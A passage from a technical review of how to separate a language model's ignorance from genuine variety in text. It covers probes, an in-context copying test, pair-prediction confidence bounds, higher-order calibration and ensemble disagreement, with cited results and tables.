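The activations may still contain the information despite this low recall, because a regression trained on squared error predicts an average. If a token has a 40% chance of a reference entropy near zero and a 60% chance of one near 2.5 bits, the best prediction is 1.5 bits. A 1-bit threshold would miss that token, even though a 40% chance is many times the base rate. A looser threshold would catch more tokens but also produce more false alarms. Ahdritz and colleagues instead showed the regression more of the rare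 low-entropy tokens in training and added a penalty for guessing too low. Recall rose to 0.27 and precision fell to 0.49.

Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge in their plain-language account that recall on realistic text is still too low for a practical tool. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues got even weaker results when they adapted the regression to newer models and compared it with ensembles, though they had only 1,152 contexts to fit it on.

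Even a correct flag is only a warning that the target may be about to guess, and the guess can still be right.

### Knowledge or kinds of token

Two things could explain the high scores on balanced data. The target's activations may represent whether a question has a definite answer that the target lacks. Alternatively, the probe may have learned which kinds of token tend to be factual. For example, "was born in the town of" leads to a place name, while "the house was" often leads to an adjective, and larger models are more often confident about place names than about adjectives. A probe that could tell from the activations which kind of word was coming would therefore score well, even if the target did not represent its own ignorance.

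The balancing step excludes only the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the probe relies on the preceding token. The probe could still rely on longer cues. For example, "born in" and "interested in" end in the same token but lead to very different words. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could pick up correlations between the labels and pairs of adjacent tokens.

Their test of Pythia's layers suggests that shallow cues matter. Activations from the first layer contained enough information to distinguish the classes on Wikipedia. By that layer, the model has combined information from earlier tokens but done little else. The researchers treat the first-layer score as a loose upper limit on what shallow cues can achieve. The limit is loose because some of what the first layer computes may not be shallow, and some simple cues may take more than one layer to compute.

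As a robustness check, the researchers also trained probes on earlier versions of Pythia 1.4B, saved partway through its training. A linear probe on a version 6% of the way through training had an AUC of 0.91 on Wikipedia, slightly better than the 0.86 for the finished model. The early version did much worse than the finished model on code (0.57 versus 0.75) and Stack Exchange (0.69 versus 0.80), and both scored 0.68 on the parliamentary text. Each version of the target produces its own set of tokens in the band, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a probe can do well on Wikipedia using fairly crude features, and that the features that carry over to other kinds of text develop later in training.

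The main evidence for the first explanation is that probes transfer between kinds of text. A probe that had only memorized phrases from encyclopedia articles should fail on code. Ahdritz and colleagues initially thought the activations might simply be rich enough to contain many things correlated with epistemic uncertainty. The transfer results moved them toward the view that models may "natively encode" this uncertainty, though they aren't sure what is going on.

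That step is not fully convincing. Transfer makes it unlikely that the probe relies on surface phrases, but the probe could still rely on an abstract feature that describes what kind of token comes next. A model that handles both prose and code probably has some general way of representing that a name or a number comes next. A probe using that feature would transfer well without detecting anything about what the target knows.

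However, the kind of token alone does not easily explain the probe's performance, because the negative class includes facts that neither model knows, such as the missing date of death on which LLaMA 30B was unsure. A probe that marked every date as positive would get those tokens wrong. To reach 0.94, the probe may need some indication of which facts a larger model would know.

It is also unclear why next-token training would produce a representation of knowability. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that factual tokens may depend more than others on information earlier in the prompt. A model that distinguishes factual tokens from others could then use that information better, which would lower its loss.

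### Evidence from newer probes

Most later probes predict whether a statement is true, using labels from answer keys or web searches, instead of predicting a larger model's entropy. Their results still help explain what activations contain.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information, true or not. They gave 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts about Wikidata facts to LLaMA-3-8B, which completed 3,506 correctly. They sorted the errors by blocking the model's attention to the prompt's subject and measuring how much its output distribution changed. A large change meant the error came from an association with the subject, as when a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name. A small change meant the model had guessed without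 using anything it had learned about the subject.

There were 1,406 errors of association and 7,381 unassociated guesses. Existing methods for detecting false statements worked well on the guesses, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on the errors of association. The activations behind these errors largely overlapped with those behind correct answers. When trained to decline to answer, the model learned to refuse in 82% of the cases where it would have guessed, but in only 33% of the cases where it would have made an error of association.

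The results depended heavily on how well known the subject was. For the subjects whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, 5% of the answers were correct and 94% were unassociated guesses. For those with the most views, 52% were correct and 34% were unassociated guesses, and most of the remaining errors came from associations. The activations for a subject were also slightly weaker when the model was about to guess, by about 5% in the middle layers.

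This suggests an explanation between the two above. If the activations indicate both what kind of token comes next and how familiar the subject is, a probe can combine them to estimate whether a larger model would know the answer. A larger model has probably learned the birthplace of a moderately well-known politician, but probably not that of an obscure one. The probe would be detecting real information about the target's knowledge, but the target would not need a separate representation of what is knowable. This seems the most plausible account of the 2024 results, though the evidence is indirect because Cheang's team compared recall with guessing, while in the 2-to-3-bit band the target's predictions are uncertain in both classes.

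*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, the signs of whether its answer is true depend mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When it lacks the knowledge, they depend on patterns in the answer it has generated. A probe that scores words after the model has written them can use both sources, but one that predicts before the next token exists, as in the experiments with LLaMA and Pythia, can't use the second source for that token.

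All of these methods have trouble detecting confident errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted factual questions by how strongly the names in the question and answer were associated. As the association grew stronger, models became more confident in their wrong answers, and every detection method the paper tested got worse. For the strongest associations, most were barely better than chance. A probe restricted to tokens where the target's entropy is 2 to 3 bits would skip most of these errors, because the entropy there is likely to be low.

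In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model writes. Their work is the nearest recent counterpart to a token-level probe for missing knowledge. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for evidence about each such detail in the models' answers. In a test with planted errors, this labeling procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

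The table gives the AUCs of linear probes and of output entropy for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The probes use a layer near the end of the model, so late layers can work too, not just middle ones.

| Test | Entropy, 8B | Linear probe, 8B | Entropy, 70B | Linear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, general topics | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long answers, medical | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
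| Short trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Entropy did much better on trivia than on long answers, and for the 8B model it even beat the linear probe on trivia. One would expect this if entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A trivia question usually has one right answer, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. In a long answer, the model also chooses which details to mention and how to phrase them, so high entropy is a weaker sign of ignorance.

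Obeso and colleagues say their probes are not yet reliable enough for practical use. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the real details in long answers, linear probes on the two models caught 58% to 65% of the invented ones. Training small add-on weights inside the model along with the probe raised this to about 70%. Even at 70%, fewer than half of the flags would be correct if one detail in ten were invented.

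Their most informative experiment for the dispute tested probes on text written by other models. Each probe, with its add-on weights, read the activations of its own model while that model processed another model's answer. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. The probes had no access to the writer's activations, so they can't depend mainly on traces of the writer's uncertainty. They may respond to signs of invention in the text, or to whether the reading model recognizes the details. All the probes did worse on answers written by larger models, which favors recognition. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the smaller reading models may lack the knowledge to confirm correct details in those answers.

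The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.86, although they were trained on factual text and the problems contained no names or dates. This is hard to explain if the probes only recognize certain kinds of token. But wrong solutions could contain other signs of error, so the result doesn't show that the probes can distinguish knowable from unknowable information in general.

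Probes transfer much less well in some other studies. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input to probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using seven sets of questions. When the training and test questions came from the same set, linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labeled examples were enough for useful results. Scores fell clearly on new sets, especially on new types of question, and raw activations lost much of their advantage over simpler inputs such as the probabilities of the top few tokens. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw activations may contain task-specific biases.

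More complex probes generally made transfer worse in their experiments. In the LLaMA results, however, adding a hidden layer to probes reading the middle layer made no difference on Wikipedia and slightly improved transfer to code, from 0.82 to 0.84 with the 30B reference and from 0.79 to 0.82 with the 65B one. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes capture only shallow, local patterns, and reports better token-level detection with nonlinear ones. Better detection on familiar text doesn't show that nonlinear probes transfer better, because a more flexible probe is also better at learning the peculiarities of its training set.

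A more direct test would hold the kind of token fixed. For example, one could test the probe only on birthplaces where the target's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits, and check whether the probe still separates those the reference knows from those it doesn't. If the AUC fell to 0.5, the probe would have been recognizing only kinds of token. If it stayed high, one could repeat the test with subjects matched for how often they appear in the training data. Any remaining signal would be much better evidence that the target represents which facts are knowable.

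## Methods that use a second answer and no larger model

Training a probe still requires a reference model to produce the labels. Three other methods avoid this by measuring how one answer changes the prediction of another. Suppose we know that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails. We would forecast 50/50 for the first toss of either coin. If it lands heads, our forecast for the fair coin's next toss stays the same, but we can predict every later toss of the trick coin because we have learned which kind it is.

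The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which a calibrated model can't tell two equally common contexts apart and gives two tokens 50% each in both. The model would see one true continuation of a context before predicting a second, independent continuation of that context.

| True distributions in the two contexts | Chance that two answers agree | Information from the first answer | Epistemic part |
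|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 82% | 0.320 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With true distributions of 90/10 and 10/90, two answers agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Seeing the first answer therefore moves the best forecast of the second from 50/50 to 82/18, and the forecast's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.680. The drop is smaller than the epistemic part because one answer only partly reveals which context this is. It can't be larger, because the first answer helps predict the second only through what it reveals about the context.

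### The In-Context Learning Test

Ahdritz and colleagues applied this idea to existing models without any further training. Language models can pick up new information from their prompts, which researchers call in-context learning. The team guessed that a model would copy a suggested answer more readily when it lacked a fact than when many continuations were acceptable. Their test has four steps:

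1. Run the target on the prompt and take its most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a longer input that contains the prompt, the candidate, a marker for the start of a new document, and the prompt again.
3. Run the target on each of these inputs and compute its output entropy.
4. Take the lowest of these entropies. A low value counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

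If the input begins with "Vänern is the largest lake in Finland" and then repeats the prompt, a model that hasn't learned the country should give "Finland" a higher probability, although this is false. If it begins with "Vänern is located", the model should still give probability to other continuations, such as "the", "a" and "deep". The candidates come from the target model itself, so they add no knowledge about lakes, and the test measures only how much a candidate in the input changes the model's prediction.

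The marker makes the suggestion look like a separate document. A fact that more training would teach should appear in many documents, so seeing it in one is a reason to expect it in the next. One writer's choice of words after "Vänern is" is much weaker evidence of what another writer will choose.

To check that a model could learn to copy selectively, the researchers trained one with about 100 million parameters on questions and answers written as bits. The first bit gave the type of question, the following bits identified the question, and the last bit was the answer. For one type, the researchers chose each answer at random once and kept it fixed, so the model could memorize it. For the other, they drew a new random answer each time the question appeared. Some prompts contained the same question twice.

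In the examples shown, the trained model at first gave both answers about the same probability for both types of question. When the input included an earlier copy of the question with an answer, the model gave that answer more probability if the question was the one with a fixed answer, even when the answer supplied was wrong. For the question with changing answers, its prediction did not change. However, the experiment made the task easy, because one bit identified the type of question and the repeated questions rewarded copying only where answers were fixed.

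For real text, the team used labels from a larger LLaMA model, with the same filtering and balancing as for the probes. The table compares the AUC of the copying test with that of the target's ordinary output entropy.

| Target / reference | Entropy band | Output entropy | Copying test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 3–4 bits | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.68 |
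| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 3–4 bits | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B / 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The test clearly captures information that the entropy does not, but it is far weaker than the linear probes, which scored 0.93 and 0.94 for the 7B target in the lower band. It was also weaker with the larger target.

The document marker was essential. In a separate set of runs with the 7B and 30B models, the standard test scored 0.68. Replacing the start-of-document marker with an end-of-document marker reduced this to 0.62, and removing the marker reduced it to 0.56, no better than output entropy. The choice of candidates mattered less. Using only the single most likely token gave 0.65, the top 20 gave 0.68, and ten random tokens gave 0.61. Placing irrelevant text between the suggestion and the repeated prompt lowered the score to 0.64.

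Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. For the biography that breaks off before a date of death, the copying test's result contradicted the "aleatoric-like" label and may well have been right. Ahdritz and colleagues note that the test often fails where the larger model lacks knowledge too. It also fails in cases where the larger model has the knowledge, such as the football club's name beginning "Rethymniak".

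### Copying for other reasons

The test failed on Pythia. Its AUC on Wikipedia was 0.53 or 0.54 for targets of 70 million to 1 billion parameters with a 12-billion-parameter reference, while output entropy scored 0.54 to 0.60. Pythia models of every size tended to repeat the earlier text word for word, whatever the prompt. The researchers suspect that the document markers are the cause, but did not confirm it. LLaMA has separate tokens for the start and end of a document, while Pythia has only an end token.

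Chat models also accept suggestions for reasons unrelated to ignorance. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. They first asked each model every question 50 or 100 times and called the model certain of its answer if it always gave the same one. Then, after the model answered a shortened version of the question, the user suggested a different, wrong option.

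On the economics questions, the models switched to the suggestion 10.1% of the time on average when certain and 37.6% when uncertain. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. These figures support the idea behind the copying test, since each question has one right answer and most of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic. However, copying varies widely between models. Qwen 2.5 32B switched on 48.9% of the diagnosis questions it had been certain about, while Olmo 3.1 32B switched on about 5% of the business questions whether certain or not. A threshold that works for one model may therefore be useless for another. Guo and colleagues also found that models switched more often when the suggestion was plausible or the user seemed to be an expert.

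In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which applies the same idea to whole answers. The model is given the question again, along with answers it has already given. If these change its next answer a lot, the uncertainty is classed as epistemic. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) group it with methods that manipulate the input. They object that such methods transfer poorly to prompts containing worked examples, where small changes in the input can have large and unpredictable effects.

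### Training on pairs of answers

A model trained only on ordinary text may copy too much or too little. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, instead teach the model how much one answer should affect the next. Each of their training examples contains an input $x$ and two independent answers to it, such as the labels that two people gave the same photograph. The model predicts the first answer from the input alone, and the second from the input and the first answer. Training minimizes the usual loss on both:

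$$-\log q_1(y_1\mid x) \;-\; \log q_2(y_2\mid y_1,x)$$

The title compares the model to a student who peeks at a neighbor's paper. An expert gains nothing by peeking, so the amount a student gains shows how much they didn't know.

Only training requires the second person. Afterward, a program can take any candidate answer $y$ and compute its probability twice, once normally and once with $y$ itself supplied as the first answer. The ratio is the cheat-corrected confidence:

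$$C(y\mid x) = \frac{q_1(y\mid x)}{q_2(y\mid y,x)}$$

The confidence is $0.5/0.5 = 1$ for a coin known to be fair and $0.5/1 = 0.5$ for the trick coin. If a model has no idea when someone's birthday is, seeing a date raises that date's probability from 1/365 to 1, so the confidence is 1/365. In a story where 365 words would fit equally well, the output entropy is the same, but seeing one of the words doesn't change its probability, so the confidence is 1.

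The confidence comes with a guarantee. Consider all the inputs that the model treats alike, and let $p$ be the true probability of answer $y$, which may differ among them. If the model is calibrated at predicting pairs, $q_1(y\mid x)$ is the average of $p$ over this group, and the predicted probability of getting $y$ twice is the average of $p^2$. Therefore

$$C(y\mid x) = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[p])^2}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]} \;\le\; P(p>0)$$

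The inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It means that $y$ is a possible answer for at least a fraction $C$ of the inputs in the group. Johnson and colleagues call an answer whose true probability is zero a statistical hallucination. If a program gives only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, at most 5% of them will be statistical hallucinations.

The same two probabilities also show how accurate the model's own probability is. The expected squared difference between $q_1(y\mid x)$ and the true probability is

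$$V(y\mid x) = q_1(y\mid x)\,\big[q_2(y\mid y,x) - q_1(y\mid x)\big]$$

When the true distributions are 90/10 and 10/90, this gives $0.5\times(0.82-0.5) = 0.16$, which is the square of the actual error of 0.4. It also gives a confidence interval. For instance, if $V$ is 0.0005, the model's probability is within 0.1 of the true one for at least 95% of such inputs.

These guarantees require the model to be calibrated over pairs of answers, which is more demanding than ordinary calibration. The program that chooses an answer may use the input only through the model's predictions. The guarantees hold on average over inputs, so they may fail for a particular question. They also concern the distribution that supplied the training answers, so repeating a misconception that is common in that distribution doesn't count as a statistical hallucination.

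The bound can also be loose. In the 90/10 example, the confidence is $0.5/0.82 = 0.61$, so the upper bound on the hallucination rate is 39%, but the true rate is zero because both answers are possible in both contexts.

For questions with two outcomes, a collection of fresh pairs can replace the assumption of calibration. Code the outcomes as 0 and 1, and let the model predict a probability $q$ of 1 when the true probability is $p$. Because the two answers are independent,

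$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1-q)(Y_2-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The random variation in the two answers cancels on average, leaving only the model's error. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the answers agree and −0.25 when they differ. The answers agree with probability 0.82, so the average is $0.82\times0.25 - 0.18\times0.25 = 0.16$. Johnson and colleagues use such products to correct a model's estimates of its own error, and they prove that the resulting intervals hold for any model and any true distribution. This guarantee is impossible with only one answer per input unless further assumptions are made.

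### Photographs, digits of pi and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues first tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people chose each label, and the researchers could use the many labels to measure its error. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the center of each image. The table gives the squared error each method predicted and the squared error it actually made, summed over classes.

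| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder images, but its predicted error didn't change. Pair prediction's error estimate followed the increase closely, because the second label still showed there was more to learn even where all the networks failed in the same way. On this small dataset, the pair-prediction models sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

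The experiment closest to language modeling used the digits of pi. A small, 19-million-parameter transformer learned to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were randomly chosen true statements that varied in wording and content, and early digits came up more often than later ones. For a late digit, the model's predictions therefore involved both kinds of uncertainty, because it hadn't learned the digit and there were many ways to describe it.

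The following table shows four of its statements about digit 2,506, which it had not learned. The last column gives the share of the ten digits for which the statement is true. A calibrated model that considered all ten digits equally likely would have a confidence equal to this share.

| Statement | Probability | Probability after seeing the statement | Confidence | True for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
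| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.22% | 2.36% | 0.09 | 10% |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.51% | 1.80% | 0.28 | 30% |
| "That's an even number" | 2.55% | 4.77% | 0.53 | 50% |
| "Sure, that's six" | 0.82% | 3.24% | 0.25 | 10% |

Every statement has a low probability, partly because there are many ways to reply. Dividing by the second probability removes most of this effect. The first three confidences are close to the ideal values, but the confidence in "Sure, that's six" is much too high.

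Across 120 sampled statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was generally slightly below the limit that the confidence implied. Filtering by confidence left fewer false statements, or about as many, compared with filtering by probability or using a method that groups answers by meaning. But some confidences exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases they reached about 10,000, usually because the sampled statement was malformed. The researchers therefore recommend accepting a statement only if its confidence is close to 1, whether slightly above or slightly below.

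In a third test, a model learned to cross a grid containing a frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but that patch was visible to the model only half the time. Plain imitation would sometimes send the model across the unsafe patch. When restricted to paths with a confidence within 0.05 of 1, the model still crossed the lake if the patch was visible and went around it if the patch was hidden.

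Together, these experiments are good evidence that the method works when independent pairs are available. However, they used an artificial language and small models, and Johnson and colleagues leave large models to future work.

### More than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) extends pair prediction to any number of answers. It defines a $k$-snapshot as $k$ independent answers to the same input. A model is $k$-th-order calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same prediction, snapshots occur with the predicted frequencies. With $k=1$ this is ordinary calibration, and with $k=2$ it is the condition in the pair-prediction guarantee. As $k$ grows, $k$-th-order calibration approaches higher-order calibration, in which the model correctly predicts the whole mixture of true distributions among those inputs.

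A higher-order calibrated model has an accurate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, in the following sense. Let $[x]$ be the group of inputs that receive the same prediction as $x$, and $p_{x'}$ the true distribution for an input $x'$ in that group. Then

$$\text{estimated aleatoric uncertainty at } x \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\in[x]}\big[H(p_{x'})\big]$$

The rest of the output entropy is epistemic and equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions in the group to their mean. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, and the model family need not contain the true distribution.

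In the paper's main example, a model predicts from X-rays that a bone has a 50% chance of needing a cast. Two doctors then independently give a yes-or-no opinion on each scan.

| Scans with a 50% prediction | Both say yes | Both say no | They disagree | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are as ambiguous as a coin flip | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| Half clearly need a cast, half clearly don't | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
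| An equal mix of these groups | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0.5 |

With one opinion per scan, all three rows would look the same, because half the opinions in each row would be yes. With two opinions per scan, the pair always agrees if the answer is fixed, even though the model can't predict it, and agrees half the time if each opinion is a coin flip.

The last column uses Brier entropy, $4p(1-p)$, a measure of spread that runs from 0 to 1 for two outcomes. Two doctors disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average Brier entropy is twice the rate of disagreement. Pairs of answers are therefore enough to determine the aleatoric part exactly.

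Pairs of answers don't determine the usual entropy in bits. Suppose that in one hospital every scan has true odds of 90/10, favoring a cast on half the scans and no cast on the other half. In a second hospital, all doctors would agree on 64% of scans, again split evenly between cast and no cast, and the other 36% have odds of 50/50. Two doctors agree 82% of the time in both hospitals, yet the average entropy is 0.469 bits in the first and 0.36 in the second. A third opinion doesn't help, since three doctors all agree 73% of the time in both. A fourth does distinguish the hospitals, because four doctors all agree on 65.6% of scans in the first and 68.5% in the second.

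Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues prove that large enough snapshots can estimate the ordinary entropy to any desired accuracy, but the required snapshot size rises quickly. In their bound, the distance from full higher-order calibration includes a term of $|\mathcal{Y}|/(2\sqrt{k})$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers and $k$ is the number of opinions in a snapshot. For a yes-or-no question, 100 opinions bring this term down to 0.1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound is uninformative until $k$ exceeds about 150 million. This is a worst-case result, and real text may be much easier, but the method suits questions with few possible answers.

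The researchers also describe how to add higher-order calibration to a finished model. They sort inputs into groups by the model's ordinary prediction, collect snapshots for each group, and use the observed collection as the new prediction. They tested this on CIFAR-10H with 100 groups, defined by the most likely class and its probability. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per snapshot, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views that people could easily identify, while those with the largest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

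Every image in a group gets the same estimate, so the estimate may be wrong for a particular image even when the guarantee holds. As with ordinary calibration, a model that ignored its input could still satisfy the condition. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a related check called epistemic calibration, which tests whether reported epistemic uncertainty matches how widely predictions scatter around the truth. The check revealed large differences between methods whose predictions were about equally good.

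### Why text rarely supplies a second answer

A long context usually occurs only once in a body of text, so there is only one continuation to learn from. When a passage occurs again, the repeat is often a quotation or copy, so its continuation isn't an independent answer. Sampling twice from the target doesn't help either. The two samples are independent draws from the same distribution $q$, so they agree equally often whether $q$ is spread out because of ignorance or real variety.

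In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extend pair prediction to numerical measurements, where the covariance between two answers replaces the agreement rate. They also prove what goes wrong if the same answer is used twice. Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common experimental settings, whose average readings are 18 and 22, and each reading has a noise variance of 9. The total variance is 13, of which 4 comes from confusing the settings. If each pair consists of two independent readings from the same setting, the covariance is 4, which is exactly the epistemic part. If each pair is one reading written down twice, the covariance is 13, and the model counts all of the noise as epistemic uncertainty.

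This may partly explain why the copying test works so poorly on real models. The small model trained on bits was given repeated questions with independent answers, so it could learn when copying was a mistake. In ordinary text, a repeated passage tends to continue as before, even where the original writer had a free choice of words. Training on such text therefore encourages a model to copy everything, as Pythia does. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

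Some settings offer independent answers. Engineers repeat measurements, and Foglia and colleagues used data from a wind tunnel. Companies that hire people to write or label training examples can give two people the same task, and Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning this way. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that a smaller model can also learn from many samples drawn from a larger one, but then the larger model again stands in for the true distribution. Other questions, such as how a particular patient's illness turned out, can never have a second answer.

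### Using the model's own answers

Two recent methods try to manage without independent answers by treating a language model as a statistician who updates beliefs from examples in the prompt. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, start with a prompt containing labeled examples $D$ and a question $x$. They add an auxiliary question $z$, let the model simulate an answer $u$ to it, and measure how uncertain the model then is about $x$. The average over simulated answers is

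$$V_a = \mathbb{E}_u\big[H(Y\mid x,z,u,D)\big]$$

If the model's predictions are consistent with some set of beliefs, $V_a$ can't be lower than the aleatoric uncertainty under those beliefs. Subtracting $V_a$ from the original entropy therefore gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. The bound holds for any auxiliary questions, so a program can search for those that give the lowest $V_a$.

In the earlier example, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the entropy is 1 bit before any flips. The average entropy falls to 0.918 bits after one simulated flip and to 0.777 after ten. The estimated epistemic part therefore rises from 0.082 to 0.223 bits, approaching the correct 0.279 from below. This requires no real flips, because the simulated ones only bring out what the forecaster's beliefs already imply.

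If the auxiliary question is the same as the original question, the method becomes a version of the copying test that uses the average entropy instead of the lowest. Jayasekera and colleagues add two safeguards. The order of the examples shouldn't matter, so they shuffle the examples and average the predictions. Simulated answers shouldn't change the prediction on average, so they reject auxiliary questions that shift it too far.

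These safeguards don't catch every failure. Suppose a model always copies the answer it has just seen. Its entropy after each simulated answer is zero, so the method finds no aleatoric uncertainty. The copied answers occur in the original proportions, so the average prediction doesn't change and the question passes the check. The model behaves consistently, as if every question had one fixed answer, and only independent answers from the world could show that this is false for most text.

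Chung and colleagues work with the model's activations instead of simulated answers. To find the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for a task, they scramble the labels in the prompt and check which heads' normal activations best restore the right answer. For a new prompt, they add up these heads' activations and insert the sum into a later step of the model's computation. The sum is meant to represent the task as the model has understood it. They use the entropy of the resulting prediction as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and count the rest of the original prediction's entropy as epistemic.

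Their tests change one kind of uncertainty at a time. Giving some of the examples wrong labels should raise the aleatoric part, while rephrasing the question or inserting odd characters should raise the epistemic part. In simple two-class tasks, they used the decomposition from Jayasekera and colleagues and found that the two parts mostly changed as expected in large models but changed together in small ones. Chung and colleagues report that their own method measures uncertainty more reliably than the alternatives on this kind of test.

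Both methods treat uncertainty as epistemic if more examples of the task in the prompt would reduce it. That is useful for a classifier built from a prompt, but a sentence about Lake Vänern in an article comes with no labeled examples, and more sentences about other lakes wouldn't reveal which country Vänern is in.

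## Disagreement among models of the same size

Text rarely contains a second independent answer, but a developer can train a second model. In the simplest kind of ensemble, the members share a design and training data and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. After "Vänern is", well-trained members should produce much the same spread-out distribution. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", members that haven't learned the country may disagree, with one giving more probability to Norway and another to Finland. Their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and detecting it doesn't require any member to be better than the others.

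### What pooling reveals

To measure the disagreement, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool the members' predictions and see how much the loss falls. They mainly use the geometric pool, which averages the log probabilities of the $S$ members and rescales the result by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$q_G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{s=1}^{S} q_s(y)^{1/S}$$

Let $\bar L$ be the members' average loss, $L(q_G)$ the pool's loss and $E$ the irreducible loss. Adding and subtracting the pool's loss splits a member's average excess risk in two:

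$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{member's excess risk}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L(q_G)}_{\text{ensemble spread (visible)}} + \underbrace{L(q_G) - E}_{\text{pool's excess risk (invisible)}}$$

This is the log-loss counterpart of the squared-error result that Futami and colleagues proved. The spread can be computed from the predictions alone. Taking the logarithm of the first formula shows that the pool's loss on any token is the members' average loss on that token plus $\log Z$. The spread at a context is therefore $-\log Z$, whichever token comes next. It is zero when all the members agree and positive otherwise.

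The second part is the error that remains after pooling, and its size can't be determined from the members' predictions alone. Suppose one member outputs 50/50 and another outputs 80/20. Their geometric pool is 67/33 and the spread is 0.076 bits. The table shows possible interpretations of this result.

| True distribution | Member's average excess risk | Spread | Pool's excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
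| 67/33 | 0.076 bits | 0.076 bits | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.292 bits | 0.076 bits | 0.216 bits |
| 99/1 | 0.590 bits | 0.076 bits | 0.514 bits |

The members' disagreement accounts for all of their excess risk in the first row and 13% of it in the last. Distinguishing the rows requires a predictor with a lower loss than the pool. The disagreement is the members' average loss minus the loss of the pool, which acts as the reference model. Like any such difference, it can't exceed the members' average excess risk, and a better reference model would capture more of that risk.

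The more common measure of disagreement is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus their average entropy. Users usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, so they count any ignorance the members share as aleatoric when it is epistemic. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. All ten networks in the ensemble failed to follow the oscillations. On the left, the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was substantial and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was small, the reverse of the truth.

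Even the errors that vary from model to model are only partly visible in such an ensemble. Its members share one training set, so their disagreement doesn't reflect how their predictions would change with a different sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues measured this effect by drawing 20 datasets and training ten networks on each, and found a larger variance than the ensemble's estimate. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

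### Disagreement in larger models

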